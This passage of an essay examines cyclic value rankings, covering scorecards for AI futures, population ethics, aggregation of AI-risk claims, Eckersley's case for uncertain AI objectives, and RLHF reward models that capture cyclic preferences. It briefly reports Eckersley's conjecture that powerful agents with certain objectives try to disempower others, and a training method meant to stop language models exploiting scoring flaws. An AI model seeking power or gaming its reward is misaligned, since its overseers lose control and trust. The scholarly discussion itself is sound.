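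Comparing fixed scores two at a time also cannot reproduce a ranking of two options that changes when a third appears, as in Voorhoeve's example of the three illnesses. The rule for combining scores could consider all the options, but then the weight of each score would vary with the alternatives, which is most of what Temkin means by calling value comparative. Even in the model of the hundred populations, the importance of total well-being varies from pair to pair. Muñoz accepts that this is comparative in a broad sense and says it is too early to conclude that we should always use fixed scores.

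If an outcome's scores are fixed, an evaluator can record them once and reuse them when a new option appears, as long as they also record the rule for combining scores. If the values themselves are comparative, each new option may require the evaluator to score all the outcomes again.

### A scorecard for three futures

Suppose AI could lead to one of three futures. In X, AI systems run the economy very well, but people have little control over their own lives. In Y, people do largely as they please, while the few who own the AI systems take most of the gains. Z is slightly less prosperous than Y but much fairer. These invented scores run from 0 to 10:

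| Future | Well-being | Freedom | Fairness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 100 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 45 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 144 |

Adding each future's scores ranks X first, then Z, then Y. Multiplying them ranks Z first, then X, then Y, because one low score sharply lowers the product. Both methods reduce each future's scores to a single number, which restores Muñoz's third condition, so neither can produce a cycle.

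A third method is majority rule, under which one future is better than another if it scores higher on most dimensions. X beats Y on well-being and fairness, Y beats Z on well-being and freedom, and Z beats X on freedom and fairness. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox with dimensions in place of voters. It includes all three futures, so the voting rules for choosing from cycles permit any of them.

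The obvious flaw in majority rule is that it ignores the size of each win. In Muñoz's example, the philosopher Dina's work scores 10 for depth, 0 for elegance and 1 for funniness, while Fumi's scores 0, 1 and 2. Fumi ranks above Dina because she wins on two dimensions by one point each, despite trailing by ten points in depth. Muñoz thinks it would be ridiculous to insist on such results and uses the rule only to show that fixed scores can produce a cycle. The rule has the same flaw on the scorecard, where Z would still beat X even if X's well-being were a thousand.

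Yet because majority rule ignores the size of the differences between scores, it also avoids a problem that affects sums and products. If we double every freedom score, the sums become 19 for X, 24 for Y and 22 for Z, which reverses the ranking. The products all double, so their order stays the same. But if we add 10 to every score, which only moves the zero point, the products become 3,600 for X, 3,135 for Y and 3,584 for Z, and X overtakes Z. It is hard to say what one unit of freedom is, or how unfair a future must be to score zero. Majority rule needs neither units nor a zero point because it uses only the order of the scores within each column.

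But the result depends on the number of columns. If we split well-being into health and happiness and give each future its well-being score for both, X beats Y by three columns to one, and Y beats Z by three to one, but X and Z win two columns each. This removes the cycle, but transitivity still fails because X is not better than Z. Muñoz requires one dimension for each distinct way of being good, which would help here if we could agree on whether health and happiness are distinct.

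Anyone using a scorecard should therefore choose the columns, the units and the rule before looking at the totals, and then check whether reasonable changes to them alter the result. If one future scored highest in every column, all three rules would put it first. In this example, no future does, and whether X is better than Z depends on the rule.

### A column that depends on the alternatives

Suppose we add a column for how each future affects particular people, according to the Narrow Person-Affecting View. A community of settlers would exist at level 50 in X and at level 80 in Z, but would never exist in Y. What should we enter for them under X?

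| Futures available | How the settlers count in X |
|---|---|
| X and Y | They do not count, since they exist only in X and could not be better off |
| X, Y and Z | X harms each of them by 30, since they would be better off in Z |
| X and Z | Their full level of 50 counts, since they exist either way |

We cannot fill in this column until someone specifies which futures are possible. Even then, discovering a new possibility may change a future's entry, though the future itself stays the same.

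Recording the settlers' levels with a gap for Y, as Muñoz does for Alan, Betty and Chico, would preserve the information, but we would still have to decide how much those levels count.

The problem grows with the length of time considered. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after enough generations, two futures may have no inhabitants in common. If only those two are available, the non-identity problem then extends to everyone alive in them. If many futures are possible, the same people might appear in several of them, and the entries would depend on details that nobody could know.

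### When widely shared goods come apart

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine whether people would steer towards a future that achieves most of the value it could. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect the columns of a scorecard to matter more as technology improves health, wealth and autonomy, even though people who disagree about ethics often agree that all three are good.

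MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people agree about these goods partly because the goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has enough of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and advanced technology will let them pursue it much more precisely. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a cure for malaria today. But a life designed for maximum pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart.

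If this is right, the method of combining scores may matter most in futures where technology can achieve the most. When one future is better than another on every dimension, any reasonable method will rank it higher, so reasonable methods disagree only when the dimensions conflict.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. To agree on which futures those are, people would have to agree on most or all of a long list of moral questions, including how to treat digital minds and whether it is good to create additional happy people. Even a few remaining disagreements could make one person's ideal future lose most of its value by another's standards.

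How much a single mistake reduces a future's value depends on how we combine the scores. Suppose a future is scored out of 10 on each of ten questions, and gets full marks on nine but only 1 on the last. Adding the scores gives 91 percent of the maximum, while multiplying them gives 10 percent. So someone who adds should count a much wider range of futures as good than someone who multiplies, even if they agree on every score.

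MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 percent. Such an estimate requires a scale with units and a zero, not just a ranking, so someone whose judgments about futures form a cycle could not make the estimate without first giving up one of those judgments.

### Adding up very small chances of survival

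MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the values of whole futures. A separate dispute is whether the enormous number of future people can make up for how little we can do for each of them. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025) includes both supporters of longtermism and critics such as Emma Curran.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or donate to research on AI security. A hundred million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the donation would halve that risk, reducing expected deaths from 100 to 50. By simple addition, the research is better because it saves 50 lives in expectation, compared with ten for the treatment.

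Curran argues that anyone who limits aggregation should tell Arthur to save the patients. Each patient has a claim to be saved from almost certain death, while each of the hundred million can claim only a reduction in risk of five in ten million. To test whether such small claims are relevant, Curran adapts Voorhoeve's idea that a claim counts only if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the competing claim. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road. Crossing carries a tiny risk of being hit by a car, but it would be wrong for him not to cross. So a tiny risk of death seems irrelevant when someone else is likely to die.

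A defender of the research might reply that we should think about the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. This reply would succeed if everyone's risk were independent, because Arthur could then expect about fifty more deaths without the research, and each of those people would have as strong a claim as a patient. But the risk from an AI catastrophe is shared, so either nobody dies or all hundred million do. Arthur can be almost certain that saving the patients would not lead to anyone else's death, so he cannot justify letting them die by saying that he expects to save fifty others.

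Curran's conclusion is about what we ought to do. She cites Temkin, among others, for the view that many small harms cannot add up to an outcome worse than one large harm. She sets that view aside, although she thinks much of her argument would apply to it too.

Temkin's Second Standard View does not apply in any simple way, because it is about trivial harms, such as colds and mosquito bites, and the catastrophe would kill a hundred million people. Someone can reject additive aggregation for headaches and still accept that this outcome is far worse than ten deaths. In Arthur's case, it is each person's chance of dying that is small. Criticising the research by appealing to the value of outcomes would therefore require a further principle about how to rank risky prospects.

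Her argument also has an uncomfortable consequence, which Curran considers in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. The chapter is about contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either remove the danger or save one patient, Donald, from a fatal illness. Removing the danger would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and it seems obvious that the government may do so. Yet each resident's complaint is much weaker than Donald's, so contractualism appears to require saving Donald.

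Curran agrees that this would be very hard to accept. She replies that a government can justify a whole programme of protection against natural disasters, because such disasters happen often enough that the programme can reasonably be expected to save lives at some point. She doubts that the same is true of attempts to prevent catastrophes in the far future.

The case against AI research then depends on how much we count as a single decision. One donation may change the risk by a few parts in ten million, but suppose that an international programme could reduce it by ten percentage points. Each person would then have a claim to a substantially better chance of survival, and Harry might well be permitted to refuse to take a one-in-ten risk of death to save a stranger. Curran's argument assumes that we have little power to influence the far future predictably, not that the danger itself is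 small. That empirical assumption may be less plausible for risks expected soon.

In the chapter, Curran also assumes that the size of the future population is fixed and that future people have the same kinds of complaints as people alive now. With these assumptions she can examine aggregation by itself, but she sets aside the problem of the person-affecting column.

### Eckersley's warning about AI objectives

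In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist then at the Partnership on AI, drew a lesson for AI design from cycles in population ethics. He began with theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In one of them, six principles that most people find compelling each require some population to be better than another, and together these requirements form a cycle. Any complete, transitive ranking of populations must therefore violate at least one of the principles.

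Eckersley expected similar conflicts among freedom, knowledge, fairness and other goods. He suspected that most of the known theorems are about well-being only because researchers have spent more than a century modelling it mathematically. He also doubted that AI systems could avoid the problem by learning their objectives from people, since human supervisors who compare two outcomes at a time will make the same conflicting judgments. He noted that a system that learns from the preferences of people who exist now may already be committed to a more person-affecting view, which is itself disputed.

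His remedy was to make an AI system's objective uncertain, either by leaving some outcomes unranked or by giving each possible ranking a probability. He proved that each approach has a limit. If we leave some outcomes unranked, at least two of the comparisons in a cycle must be uncertain. Handfield found that one pair of incommensurable neighbours is insufficient in a spectrum for the same reason.

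If we assign each judgment in a cycle of *n* judgments a probability of being false, at least one of those probabilities must be 1/*n* or more. Every transitive ranking contradicts at least one judgment in the cycle, so the probabilities must add up to at least 1.

The three futures on the scorecard reach this limit exactly. Well-being ranks them X, Y, Z, freedom ranks them Y, Z, X, and fairness ranks them Z, X, Y. Suppose each column has a one-third chance of giving the correct overall ranking. Then "X is better than Y", "Y is better than Z" and "Z is better than X" each have a two-thirds chance of being true, although they cannot all be true. In a cycle of a hundred such judgments, each could be 99 percent likely. The same arithmetic lets "almost better" form a cycle when "better" does not.

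Eckersley concluded that researchers should not give AI systems completely ordered objectives when the stakes are high. A system that is unsure which outcome is better could ask for human supervision, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing. He admitted that none of these is ideal. In a probabilistic version, the system could take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeded that of the next most likely action by a large enough margin, and otherwise ask for help.

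This approach treats a cycle as evidence that we do not know the right ranking, or that the right ranking has gaps. It keeps transitivity, so it cannot represent the view that every judgment in the cycle is true.

Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither claim, and the second is doubtful. An agent unsure which of several goals is right may still want more power, because power would help it achieve any of them.

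### Reward models and cyclic preferences

Eckersley's point about learning from comparisons applies directly to a common way of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

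The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people choose A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>)

This probability is above one half only if A's score is higher than B's. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that such a model cannot capture a pattern in which people usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

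Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. If developers never ask about A and C, the fitted scores put A above B and B above C. The model then predicts that people will choose A over C 80 percent of the time, because two sets of 2-to-1 odds multiply to 4 to 1, but people would actually choose C two-thirds of the time. As with Temkin's car buyer, the result depends on which comparisons someone makes.

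Cycles in these data have two main possible sources. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as pitching, batting and strategy do for Kraut's baseball teams. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the other, Condorcet's paradox, in which the cycle appears only when developers pool different people's choices.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a theorem that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal how preferences vary among the people who made them, and that developers need rankings of three or more answers to learn this. A cycle in training data is therefore weak evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences, and even weaker evidence that the value of the answers is cyclic.

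Developers can represent a cycle by giving each answer several numbers. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a general preference model that does this. We can picture each answer in the model's simplest form as a point on a clock face. An answer beats any other that is less than half a turn clockwise from it, so an answer at 12 o'clock beats one at 4, which beats one at 8, which beats the one at 12. Each answer's position stays the same in every comparison, so the model satisfies Muñoz's first two conditions but not the third.

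The model's developers constructed examples of cycles to test it. They took answers that already had ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and used a different rating to decide each comparison. The resulting datasets, which contained between 216 and 363 examples, can show whether a model is able to learn a cycle, but not how often people's preferences form one.

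No position on the clock face beats the answers at 12, 4 and 8 all at once, so the clock can't represent an answer that everyone prefers to all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that using more numbers helps, but that for any fixed quantity of numbers, some cycle is too complicated to allow a clear winner. The paper therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part. An answer with a high enough ordinary score beats every answer in the cycle, whatever their positions.

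Huang and colleagues trained this combined model on a standard set of comparisons and tested how often it picked the best of several answers. Built on a small language model, it was right 57.6 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for a single-score model and 56.4 percent for the better of two purely cyclic models. Built on a larger language model, it was right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the single-score model.

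These gains are modest, and the test provides little evidence about cycles, since it mostly involves picking an answer that its designers have already identified as best. We also can't infer how cyclic people's preferences are from the size of the cyclic part. The two parts separate cleanly only if the answers' positions average out to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that they did not, so the cyclic part probably included some ordinary ranking.

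Once a preference model contains cycles, developers can no longer train a language model simply to produce the highest-scoring answer. Many instead treat training as a game between two language models and look for a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time on average. If A, B and C form an even cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Huang and colleagues approach such a solution by starting with the ordinary scores and giving the cyclic part more weight in later rounds. On a test of difficult questions, with other AI models as judges, their method won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 40.9 percent for the same kind of training with single scores. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on a general preference model, and adjusts the weight of each dimension during training to discourage language models from exploiting flaws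 in the scoring.

Mixing answers works because a language model answers many questions and can vary what it does. Someone choosing among the long-run futures X, Y and Z could also draw lots, and no fixed choice would beat that lottery on average, but only one of the three futures would come about. If the majority of dimensions really settled which future is better, the inhabitants of whichever future was drawn would be living in one that was worse than another of the three.
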